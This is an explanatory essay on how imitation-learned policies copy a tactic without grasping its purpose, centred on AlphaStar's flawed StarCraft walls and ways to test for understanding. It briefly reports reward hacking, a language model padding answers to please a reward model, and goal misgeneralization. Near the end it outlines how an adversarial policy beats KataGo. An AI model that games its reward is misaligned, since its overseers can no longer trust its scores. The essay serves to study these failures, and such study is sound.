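# Imitating successful strategies without understanding them: how learned policies copy the surface of a tactic and misapply it

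## What does it mean to copy a strategy without understanding it?

In 2019 AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, put buildings at the entrance to its base, where human players build a wall to keep enemy units out. In one game it left a gap between the buildings, and it raised the movable parts of the barrier only after the enemy had run in through the gap. It had probably learned from recorded human games that good players put buildings there and raise them under attack, but it did both in a way that failed to keep the enemy out.

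A tactic is a recognisable pattern of actions that experts use for a purpose. A recording of an expert shows the pattern but usually not the purpose. A learner that copies the pattern may do well for a long time, as long as it meets situations in which experts had a reason to use it. In other situations, it may use the tactic where it is pointless or in a form that cannot work. This failure can occur wherever a system learns by imitation, including in game programs, robots that learn from human operators, and language models, whose training begins with predicting human text.

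### How a policy learns from an expert

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. It is usually a neural network, which takes in what the system observes (the situation *s*) and returns a probability for each possible action *a*, written π(a|s). A demonstration is a recorded sequence of what an expert saw and did, and imitation learning means training a policy from demonstrations. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as questions with known answers: in this situation, which action did the expert take? Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, break it into four steps. One collects demonstrations, picks a type of model, picks a loss (a number for how far the model's answers lie from the expert's), and adjusts the model until the loss is as small as possible. The usual loss is

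$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

where D is the collection of expert pairs and the E stands for the average over it. If the policy gave the expert's actual move a probability of 0.9, that pair contributes about 0.1. If it gave the move a probability of 0.01, the pair contributes 4.6. The formula has a place for the situation and a place for the action. It has none for what the expert wanted, or for what happened next.

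Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The system acts, receives a reward (a number that the designers attach to outcomes, say 1 for a win), and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The two methods are closer than they sound. In REINFORCE, an early algorithm that Gammelli and colleagues derive, each action pushes the policy in the direction

$$R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

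Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the change that makes action *a* more probable, and R(τ) is the total reward of the whole attempt. Cloning also pushes the policy along ∇ log π(a|s), but it uses the expert's action instead of the system's own, and the weight is always one. Reinforcement learning takes consequences into account through R(τ), which cloning lacks. AlphaStar was trained first by cloning and then by reinforcement learning.

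Unlike an ordinary predictor, a cloned policy also affects what it sees next through its actions. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a slightly misaligned grasp can leave a robot facing a scene that no demonstration contains. Its next action is then a guess, and the errors accumulate. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use, caused by either the policy's own mistakes or changes in the world. Because of this shift, a low loss is weak evidence that a policy will play well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares two cloned policies for the video game Pong. The one that better predicted unseen expert moves scored worse when it played.

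### Understanding as behaviour

A definition of understanding based on behaviour leaves aside whether a policy has inner experience. A cue is any feature of the situation that accompanies a tactic in the demonstrations, whether or not it is the reason for the tactic. For example, a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes is a cue for braking, but a bad reason to brake. A policy understands a tactic's purpose to the degree that it follows the purpose when the cue and the purpose would lead to different actions. Such a policy drops the tactic when it becomes useless, repairs it when it breaks, or achieves the same effect by other means.

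*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar definition, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing new if the pipe were wider. The paper adds that a trained policy is normally frozen, so it will not adjust to a changed world until somebody retrains it. On this account, the training process is the agent and the policy in general is not.

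Grasping a tactic's purpose requires less than that. A frozen policy can do it if it already has the right response to both situations and can observe which one it is in. The second condition keeps the test fair, because a useless wall shows little about a policy that had no way to find out what army was coming.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe the two usual tests. The experimenter either makes the reward less desirable or changes the task so that responding prevents the reward. In both tests, a goal-directed action should fade and a habit should mostly persist. Long training turns goal-directed actions into habits in animals, but researchers have struggled to reproduce the change in people. Vázquez-Millán,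 Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a goal-directed action will look like a habit if the experimenter has not actually made the outcome less desirable. Tests of learned policies have the same problem. If the wall still had some use in the test, a policy that builds it may not be acting out of habit.

Some philosophers would object to any definition of understanding by behaviour. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) rejects Robert Brandom's view that understanding is practical mastery. It argues that competence is what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding is a cognitive property, chiefly a grasp of explanatory connections, which people look for because they cannot test competence in every case. The distinction seems right, but it does little to weaken the behavioural definition. If understanding matters as a sign of robust competence,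 the natural place to look for it is in cases where the cue no longer matches the purpose, because competence that rests on the cue fails there. The objection does show that no finite set of tests can settle the matter, which is one reason to speak of degrees of understanding.

### Why the loss cannot tell purpose from cue

Suppose someone has 1,000 recorded games, played on two maps. On the snow map, the enemy always attacked on foot, and the experts walled off their base. On the desert map, the enemy always attacked by air, so a wall would have been useless and the experts built none. Snow is a cue that the experts will build a wall, but their reason for building it is that the enemy attacks on foot.

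| Ground | Attack | Expert recordings | Policy that follows the purpose | Policy that follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (cue present) | On foot (purpose present) | 500, all with a wall | Wall | Wall |
| Snow (cue present) | By air (purpose absent) | None | No wall | Wall |
| Desert (cue absent) | On foot (purpose present) | None | Wall | No wall |
| Desert (cue absent) | By air (purpose absent) | 500, none with a wall | No wall | No wall |

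Two policies that give the expert's choices the same probabilities in every demonstration have the same loss, because the loss is an average over the demonstrations. If both give the expert's choice a probability of 0.95 in the two recorded situations, both have a loss of 0.051, and the recordings give no reason to prefer either. Two other rules fit just as well, one that builds a wall only when snow and foot soldiers occur together and one that builds a wall when either occurs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the rule a model learns depends on its inductive biases (the sorts of rule it learns most readily) and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Here the cue has an advantage because the colour of the ground is visible from the first second, before the enemy's army is.

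More games of the same kind do not help much. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, *n* demonstrations bring the squared Hellinger distance between the copy's behaviour and the expert's to at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The copy therefore approaches the expert as demonstrations increase, but the guarantee covers only the conditions in which the expert played. A million more games on foot in the snow would tighten the bound but still leave the two middle rows of the table empty.

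Twenty games in one of those rows would do more to distinguish the two policies. Suppose that in each game the experts meet an air attack on the snow map and build no wall. The policy that follows the cue gives their choice a probability of 0.05, so its loss on each game is 3.0 and its average loss rises to 0.109, while the average for the policy that follows the purpose stays at 0.051. For some kinds of situation, though, recordings of skilled experts contain fewer such games. Skilled experts seldom leave a broken wall standing, so their recordings hardly ever show what to do about one.

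Real training runs show the same ambiguity. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 policies to imitate the same dataset, changing only the random seed. Each policy drove a simulated taxi that had to finish five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, software that works through every possible course of events, they found that 82 of the policies behaved identically and always finished. They then tested five of the 82 on seven jobs. The five finished with probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94, although the optimal policy finished every time. Policies that behave identically on the training task can therefore follow different rules, but the experiment isn't evidence about purposes as such, because nobody had planted a misleading cue.

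Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, demonstrated this kind of error on a real robot arm. They started from π0, a large pretrained policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction, and trained it further on two batches of demonstrations. One batch paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When the robot received instruction D under viewpoint A, it carried out C, because the policy had learned to choose the task from the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction.

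Xing and colleagues measure how closely such a cue is tied to the task with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equal batches that share nothing, it is 4/(C + 4), where C here is the total variety within the batches, in bits. If each batch has only one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the formula gives 1. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the untrained pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and the robot stopped doing the wrong task based on the viewpoint. The new demonstrations didn't include those pairings, but they weakened the link between viewpoint and instruction elsewhere in the data, which was enough in this small experiment.

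### Four signs of a missing purpose

A policy that has the pattern of a tactic without its purpose can go wrong in four recognisable ways.

1. It uses the tactic where the purpose is missing. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Faced with 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?"
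2. It produces an incomplete form that cannot work, such as a wall with a gap.
3. It gets the timing wrong, and the barrier goes up after the enemy is inside.
4. It does not repair the tactic when the tactic fails. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. They swapped in a partner that took a wrong order. The agent kept following, although its mounting penalties were among the things it could observe.

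None of these signs proves much alone, since human beginners also leave gaps and react late. The evidence is stronger when the policy is otherwise skilled and handles the tactic well in situations where the cue appears and the tactic serves its purpose.

### Three failures that look similar

Simple lack of skill is the easiest to distinguish. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It had lost its general ability to get around, which is different from misusing one tactic. Lack of skill doesn't explain AlphaStar's wall, since the program placed within the top 0.15% of some 90,000 players on the game's European servers, according to Scientific American.

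A policy can also competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. The cause was again a gap in the training data, which had no levels with the coin away from the end or the end without a coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

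The line between wrong goals and copied tactics is blurred here. Shah and colleagues count both the model that asks "What's 6?" and the agent that follows a bad partner as having wrong goals. This is reasonable, because the first reliably asks at least one question before answering and the second keeps up with its partner, and both are definable tasks. They require the policy to be close to optimal at some non-trivial task, and it is hard to name one for a policy that builds a wall with a hole in it.

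Reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, differs from copying a strategy without understanding it. One example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a language model that learns to write long explanations because the reward model, a second network that scores its answers, associates length with quality. The padding is useless to the reader but raises the score, and the designers can try to stop it by changing how they score answers. By contrast, leaving a gap in a wall earns AlphaStar nothing under any sensible scoring rule. Pure cloning has no reward to change, so the remedy has to come from somewhere else, such as recordings of the situations that the experts never met.

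## What did AlphaStar copy from human StarCraft players, and what did it miss?

StarCraft II is a real-time war game for two players. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings and soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. AlphaStar's trouble with walls was easiest to see when it played Terran, the race whose walls can be opened and closed.

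### What a wall has to do

A starting base often lies on high ground, with a ramp leading up to it. Nebu's *Game Guide*, published by the game's maker Blizzard, describes the usual Terran defence of two supply depots and a barracks across the ramp. Supply depots are cheap, and a player needs them anyway to support a larger army. They can also sink into the ground so that units can walk over them. The player lowers the depots to let soldiers out and raises them to keep the enemy from coming in. The barracks can fly, so some players lift it instead, but landing it takes longer than raising a depot.

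A complete wall therefore needs buildings that leave no opening and depots that are raised before the enemy arrives. *Wall Building in the Game of StarCraft with Terrain Considerations* (Rooijackers and Winands, 2018) describes a program that checks the first requirement in an older game, StarCraft: Brood War. The paper defines a wall as an arrangement of buildings and units that no enemy unit can pass. The program puts one building near the entrance, adds the others next to it, and then searches for a path wide enough for the enemy. If it finds one, it discards the layout and tries another. The search is necessary because buildings that touch on the game's grid can still have a gap of some pixels between them.

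Earlier wall-building programs ignored the gaps between buildings and cliffs, so some of their walls let enemies through, even though the programmers knew what a wall is for. A gap in one of AlphaStar's walls is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that AlphaStar had missed the wall's purpose.

Rooijackers and Winands also tested how much walls helped their own program, LetaBot, against two programs that attack very early. LetaBot won every game with walls, but only 51 of 100 with wall-building switched off. The benefit depended on the map. On the largest one, where the attackers had a long way to go, LetaBot won all 20 games without a wall.

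Incomplete walls can be useful too. *[G] Walling Mechanics*, a guide for StarCraft II players, counts buildings that only narrow an entrance as a wall. According to the guide, most players, including professionals, build walls from experience without knowing the mechanics precisely. The human games that AlphaStar learned from probably included both deliberate and careless gaps in walls.

### Learning from human games

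AlphaStar's training began with behavioural cloning. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the program trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ranking. It learned to predict each human action: what to do, with which units, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. At every step there were about 10²⁶ possible choices.

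The policy also received a summary of the player's strategy, called *z*, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and the kinds of unit, building and upgrade that appeared in the game. The researchers blanked out the summary in a tenth of cases so that the policy would also learn to play without it. They then trained the policy further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This further training raised its win rate against Elite, a built-in computer opponent, from 87% to 96% in games between two Protoss players.

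The cloned agents, trained only to predict human players' actions, earned ratings of 3,947 as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online service. Their average, 3,699, is higher than the ratings of 84% of human players. Irpan, in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, was surprised that cloning worked at all in an earlier version, because small errors can build up over the thousands of decisions in a game. He guessed that a very large collection of games by players of varying skill already contains enough mistakes and recoveries to teach a policy how to recover from its own.

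### Training against a league

Reinforcement learning came next. The agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of a game that lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. The reward didn't refer to walls, so this training could make good walls more likely only if they helped the agent win.

One of the update rules pushes the policy in the direction

$$\rho_t\,\bigl(G_t-V(s_t,z)\bigr)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)$$

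This resembles REINFORCE, but the weight on each action is based on how the result compares with a forecast, not on the total reward. V is the agent's forecast of the result from the current situation, and G is the result that followed, so an action becomes more likely if it led to a better result than forecast. The factor ρ, at most 1, corrects for games that an older version of the policy played. G follows the actual game only while the agent's next action is at least as good as expected. Once an action is worse than expected, the forecast replaces the rest of the game. An agent that builds a sound wall and blunders ten seconds later can therefore still get credit for the wall.

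The agents' opponents came from a league, a growing population of AlphaStar agents. Vinyals and colleagues trained three main agents, one for each race, together with nine "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. They saved frozen copies as they went, and after 44 days the league had almost 900 players. The main agents spent half their games on past players, and the chance of meeting a given player was proportional to

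$$(1-x)^p$$

where *x* is the probability that the agent beats that player, and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If *p* is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten. An exploiter that had found a way through a bad wall should therefore have come back again and again until the main agent dealt with it.

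Every agent in this stage started from the cloned policy, and in part of the training the main agents also received a reward for following a strategy summary from a human game. The reward compared the agent's build order with the human's by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. It compared the kinds of things built by counting the entries in which the agent's list differed from the human's. Neither number measures whether an enemy can walk between the finished buildings.

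The agents also paid a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the cloned policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose that *p*, the cloned policy, gives two openings a probability of 0.5 each. If the new policy *q* gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61. A policy can move away from a human option, but the penalty grows as the option's probability falls, whether or not the option serves any purpose.

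Vinyals and colleagues had a good reason for pulling the agent towards human play. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It is very unlikely to hit by chance on the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper in October, gives the same reason for making the agents keep exploring human strategies throughout training.

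The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players. They played under anonymous accounts, with limits on how fast they could act. They had no human build order to follow in these games, so any wall they built came from the policy itself. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the ratings don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

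### How much the human data mattered

To find out what each use of human data contributed, the researchers trained versions of AlphaStar without some of those uses. They compared the versions by Elo rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They set the rating of a program that never acts to zero. The game's built-in Very Easy opponent scores 418 and its Elite opponent 603.

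| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Cloning alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

By the paper's conversion, the version without human data would beat the Very Easy opponent in about one game in four. The step from 936 to 1,020 is more surprising, because an agent that started reinforcement learning from human play, without the penalty, would beat its own starting point in only about 58% of games. With the penalty, the agent would beat the version without it in about 83% of games. In this comparison, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came only when the penalty held the agent close to human play.

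These results suggest that the designers could not have removed AlphaStar's human habits without weakening its play. But the training runs were short and used only one map, with Protoss against Protoss, so they aren't direct evidence about Terran walls. They also don't prove that an agent needs human examples to learn StarCraft. An early DeepMind agent that learned only by playing against itself used basic strategies to beat the built-in opponents.

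### What players saw in the replays

After DeepMind released the recordings of AlphaStar's online games, StarCraft players began to analyze them for flaws. The accounts of the building failures come from these players, who knew the game well. They described single games and did not report how often AlphaStar built a sound wall.

A player who said they knew more about StarCraft than about AI reported the gap and the late depots. The same player attributed both to AlphaStar copying the habits without the reason for them.

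The late depots are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the gap between the buildings, because AlphaStar decides in advance when it will next look at the game. The wait averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the agent may react late to something unexpected. Even a policy that fully understood how to use depots as a door could therefore close it too late. The delay doesn't explain the gap. Unfamiliar maps don't explain it either, because DeepMind tested AlphaStar only on the four training maps that remained after Blizzard changed the map selection shortly before the test.

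Another case comes from *AlphaStar*, an essay by a former regular viewer of StarCraft, who found the program impressive as reinforcement learning but not as a step towards general intelligence. Playing Terran, AlphaStar trapped its new units by surrounding them with its own factories. A Terran player can lift a factory into the air to let units out, but AlphaStar destroyed one and began to rebuild it on the same spot before the units had left.

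A reader of the essay suspected that this was the purely cloned agent, which had no chance to learn from the consequences. But another reader found the recording among the released files, and it came from the middle of training, after 27 days in the league, when the agents already ranked in the top 0.5% of players. The first reader then conceded that he had overestimated what reinforcement learning had achieved. Lifting buildings was hardly an unknown action, either. Irpan had come across a theory that DeepMind delayed training Terran agents because the early ones kept lifting their buildings.

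Other players found that AlphaStar had built depots that got in its workers' way and factories far from any defence. One reported that it routinely destroyed a small piece of scenery outside its base. People do this early in the game so that they won't click on the object by accident during a battle. AlphaStar picks its target units from a list, so it hardly has that problem. If the report is right, this is a purer example of copying than the wall, because the habit is almost useless to a program even when carried out perfectly. The habit also barely hurts AlphaStar's chances of winning, so training on game results would do little to remove it.

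Some of the evidence didn't hold up. One viewer reported that AlphaStar never scouted the enemy's buildings, but withdrew the claim after seeing recordings in which it did. Another player replied to a list of AlphaStar's blunders by pointing out that professionals also sometimes call down extra workers at a base that is about to fall. People who search recordings for foolish moves will find some in anybody's games. The factory that AlphaStar destroyed and rebuilt is harder to dismiss, since even a beginner who had destroyed it to make an exit would probably use the exit.

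### A champion and a surplus of workers

*Take That, Humans!* reports that DeepMind took AlphaStar to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019, where visitors lined up to play against it. AlphaStar also beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one there. Serral had to play without his own equipment and settings, so the score probably overstates AlphaStar's strength.

The essay had argued that DeepMind was giving up before it could beat the very best players. Its author took that back after the match but found the same faults in the new games. AlphaStar won all three of its games as Protoss, but it left gaps between its buildings, and Zerg units came through and killed workers. It made up for this with very strong production and an ability to control several units at once that few people could match. It lost its only game as Terran, in which it failed to wall off its bases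 and kept building units suited to fighting off an early Zerg attack after Serral had moved on to a stronger army.

The match shows how a program can play so well and still build a bad wall. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind, praised AlphaStar for knowing when to fight and when to retreat. It also rarely forgot to produce new units. An agent with these strengths can leave a gap in its wall, lose some workers, and still win. The reward for winning then applies to everything it did in the game, including leaving the gap.

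AlphaStar also did things that people had not taught it. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes how agents in the league came to build more workers than a base normally needs. They began doing this as risky early attacks, which were popular at first, became less common. That version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Many players wondered whether building extra workers was a useful discovery, since spare workers would reduce the damage from enemy raids.

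Professionals didn't adopt AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers. Nearly two years later, a follower of the GSL, a leading Korean league, counted 1,003 games since the demonstration and knew of none in which a player had built extra workers for that reason. This doesn't prove that AlphaStar was wrong, because a habit can work against the opponents in one league and not in another, and AlphaStar's opponents were other versions of itself. But it does show that AlphaStar wasn't just reproducing human play with better reflexes. AlphaStar's training league could establish a new habit that won games, even with a penalty for departing from human play.

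### Is the missing ingredient causal reasoning?

The essay argues that AlphaStar placed buildings badly because it did not represent thoughts such as "if I did X, they could do Y, so I had better do something else". It relied only on the league, where agents that did X would lose once some agent learned to answer with Y, and training would gradually replace them. This process can produce the same behaviour as foresight, but only after agents have played out every threat. Building placement suffers most because the position of one building hardly matters, while the layout of the whole base matters a great deal. The essay concludes that no known design for reinforcement learning could produce real causal reasoning.

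Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, disagreed. He said causal reasoning looks like one more kind of computation, which a training process that improves a network step by step could eventually find. AlphaStar was also small, with 139 million adjustable numbers, of which it needs 55 million during play. Christiano's best guess was that a network would need between a trillion and a quadrillion to compete with a human. He also asked how causal reasoning differs from following rules of the form "if I see X, I do Y". The policy network of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a professional level without looking ahead, even in positions that never occurred in its training. If it is only following such rules, they must be general enough to cover new cases.

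AlphaGo Zero searched ahead during training, and its network learned to imitate the moves the search chose. AlphaStar had no search to learn from, because StarCraft hides much of the enemy's position and offers far too many actions to search. Christiano thought that search mostly makes training more stable, and perhaps up to ten times faster, but doesn't make a different kind of learning possible.

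He has the better case on the general question. A few badly placed buildings can't show what every possible network would learn, and the claim about all known designs looks weaker now than when it was made. But his objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that this policy placed buildings without regard to what they would do together, because he was arguing about what a network could learn through training, and the replays show what this one had learned by 2019.

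Another explanation needs no view about reasoning at all. In the discussion of the essay, the suggestion came up that some strategies are hard to learn because their parts bring no benefit until they are all in place. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a wall needs three buildings, the agent places them correctly with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and a complete wall adds *b* to its chance of winning while an incomplete one adds nothing. The expected gain is

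$$b\,p_1p_2p_3$$

and the benefit of placing the first building a little more reliably is proportional to *b p*₂*p*₃. If the agent gets each of the others right one time in ten, that is 0.01*b*. If it gets them right nine times in ten, it is 0.81*b*, or 81 times as much. An agent that starts from nothing gets almost no encouragement to place any one building well, even though the complete wall would be valuable.

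Vinyals and colleagues make the same argument about aircraft. It explains well why an agent would not invent the wall, but it is a weaker explanation of AlphaStar's walls. AlphaStar began with a policy cloned from people who mostly know how to close a ramp, so it should have started much nearer to nine in ten than to one in ten. And if a narrower entrance already helps the defender, as the players' guide to walls implies, then the first two buildings are useful even without the third.

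That leaves *b*, the value of a complete wall to this particular player. By the essay's account, the league's Zerg agents relied on early attacks, which walls are meant to stop, so the main agents must have faced them often. If their walls still had holes after weeks of this, they may have learned to beat the attackers with soldiers and hardly needed the wall. In that case AlphaStar had found another way to protect its base, which is one sign of understanding a tactic's purpose, and kept building the human wall as well. Or the holes may have made it lose games, but a single result, spread over thousands of actions, was too weak a signal for it to learn to close them. Rooijackers and Winands measured how much LetaBot depended on its walls by switching them off and counting the wins. Vinyals and colleagues report no such comparison for AlphaStar.

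## How can one test whether a policy knows what a tactic is for?

To find out whether AlphaStar builds walls to keep enemies out, a tester has to change the game so that a player building walls for that purpose would act differently from one building them out of habit. AlphaStar has to be able to observe the change. Preventing it from building walls and counting its wins would measure how much the walls help, but not why it builds them, because a wall can also help a player that builds it out of habit.

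### Four changes to the StarCraft wall

One option is to keep the cue and remove the purpose. The map, the ramp and the opponent's race stay as they were in the human games, but the opponent builds only flying units and AlphaStar sees them early. A policy that understands the wall should put its supply depots somewhere more convenient. It still needs depots to support an army, so the tester has to look at where they stand, not how many there are. Closing the ramp anyway counts against grasp, but only weakly if the wall costs nothing, since a policy trained to win has little reason to drop a harmless habit. (Puzzle-box experiments with children and chimpanzees use the same idea, with steps that do nothing.)

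The tester can also block the usual form of a tactic while its purpose still applies. Suppose nobody can build on the squares where players normally put the depots, and the enemy still attacks on foot. The defender could build the wall further back or block the opening with soldiers. Either response suggests that the policy understands what the wall is for, especially if it doesn't respond that way in ordinary games. Leaving the entrance open is evidence against that understanding.

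To test for repair, the tester deletes one depot from a finished wall shortly before an attack and, in a comparison game, deletes one from the middle of the base. The loss is the same size in both games, so a policy that simply replaces lost buildings will react the same way. A policy that has learned what the wall is for will hurry to close the gap at the ramp or put a unit in it. Robot benchmarks that shift objects or cameras use a similar idea.

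Finally, the tester can make the tactic harmful. If the depots jam and can no longer sink into the ground, a complete wall traps the player's own army. A policy that has seen them jam should leave an opening. Completing the wall is a clearer failure here than against flying enemies, because the habit now loses games. The test is too demanding, though, for a frozen policy whose training never included jammed depots. AlphaStar faced a similar problem in play when it trapped its new units behind its own factories. It destroyed a factory to free them, which counts in its favour, but it rebuilt the factory too soon.

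### Measuring the difference

In all four tests the tester sets some feature of the game by hand instead of waiting for it to vary. Statisticians call this an intervention and write it *do(X)*. In the example of the snow and desert maps, where the experts walled only on snow and only against attacks on foot, interventions give two useful numbers:

$$\Delta_{\text{purpose}}=P(\text{wall}\mid \text{snow},do(\text{foot}))-P(\text{wall}\mid \text{snow},do(\text{air}))$$

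$$\Delta_{\text{cue}}=P(\text{wall}\mid do(\text{snow}),\text{air})-P(\text{wall}\mid do(\text{desert}),\text{air})$$

The first score measures how much the decision to build a wall depends on the kind of attack, and the second measures how much it depends on the ground. If a policy makes its preferred choice 95% of the time, it scores 0.90 on the first and 0 on the second if it follows the purpose, and the reverse if it follows the cue. A policy that falls in between might build a wall in 95% of games against foot soldiers on snow, 60% against aircraft on snow and 5% against aircraft in the desert. It would score 0.35 for attack (0.95 − 0.60) and 0.55 for ground (0.60 − 0.05).

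A score on held-out demonstrations (recordings kept back from training) can't replace these numbers, because those recordings have no air attacks on snow either. Even if one held-out game in 500 had such an attack, a policy that got them all wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points. It could make that up by getting slightly better at predicting something unimportant, such as which worker a player picks to put up a building.

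### A chess network that drops the right move

Interventions on the game show what a policy does, but not what happens inside the network before it acts. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) examined a network from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The network passes a position through 15 layers, and an output stage then gives each legal move a probability. Using a method called the logit lens, the researchers set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and fed the result to the output stage. This gives the move the network would prefer if its calculation ended at that layer.

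The readings make sense as chess. In a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from 351 for the raw input to 1,670 for the second-to-last layer (layer 13, counting from 0) and 2,268 for the full network. But for some puzzles a middle layer had the solution and the full network didn't. In one, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate on the next move, and every other move leaves Black losing.

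| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning move's early lead is weak evidence of understanding, because the first layers favour captures in general. Layer 12 provides stronger evidence, since the probability of the bad capture on h2 drops almost to zero there and that of the good capture rises to 88.3%. The last two layers then switch to quiet queen moves. The network's separate forecast of the game's result gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the good capture and 0.3% after the queen goes to c8.

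Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 comparable ones that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To check whether the network had looked ahead at all, the researchers cut a single connection that carries information about a later move back to the first one. In the example, this lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the network was still using information about later moves, but not enough to play the right one.

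The researchers suspected that the network had a general preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activity in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, those it had solved in an earlier layer but got wrong in its final output. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the improvement may come from making it more aggressive, which suits puzzles, rather than from restoring moves it had already found.

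Leela learned this caution from games against itself, not from human games. In those games, a search program guided by the network explored possible continuations, and the network learned to imitate the search by predicting how often it visited each move. When the researchers ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Training on these positions would have corrected the network, but they probably never came up.

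The network still fails by the behavioural definition because it plays the wrong move. But the study shows that a failed test doesn't prove that the necessary calculation is missing. AlphaStar could in principle have represented the gap in its wall somewhere in its network while a habit from human play determined where the building went, and nobody can tell from the replays whether it did.

### Go programs and an attack that beginners can answer

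An opponent can also create the awkward position on purpose. In the board game Go, a player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

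The adversary plays Go so poorly that it loses to amateurs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how it beats KataGo. The adversary forms a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't react until it is too late. Human experts can copy the attack, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that novices can easily learn to defend against it.

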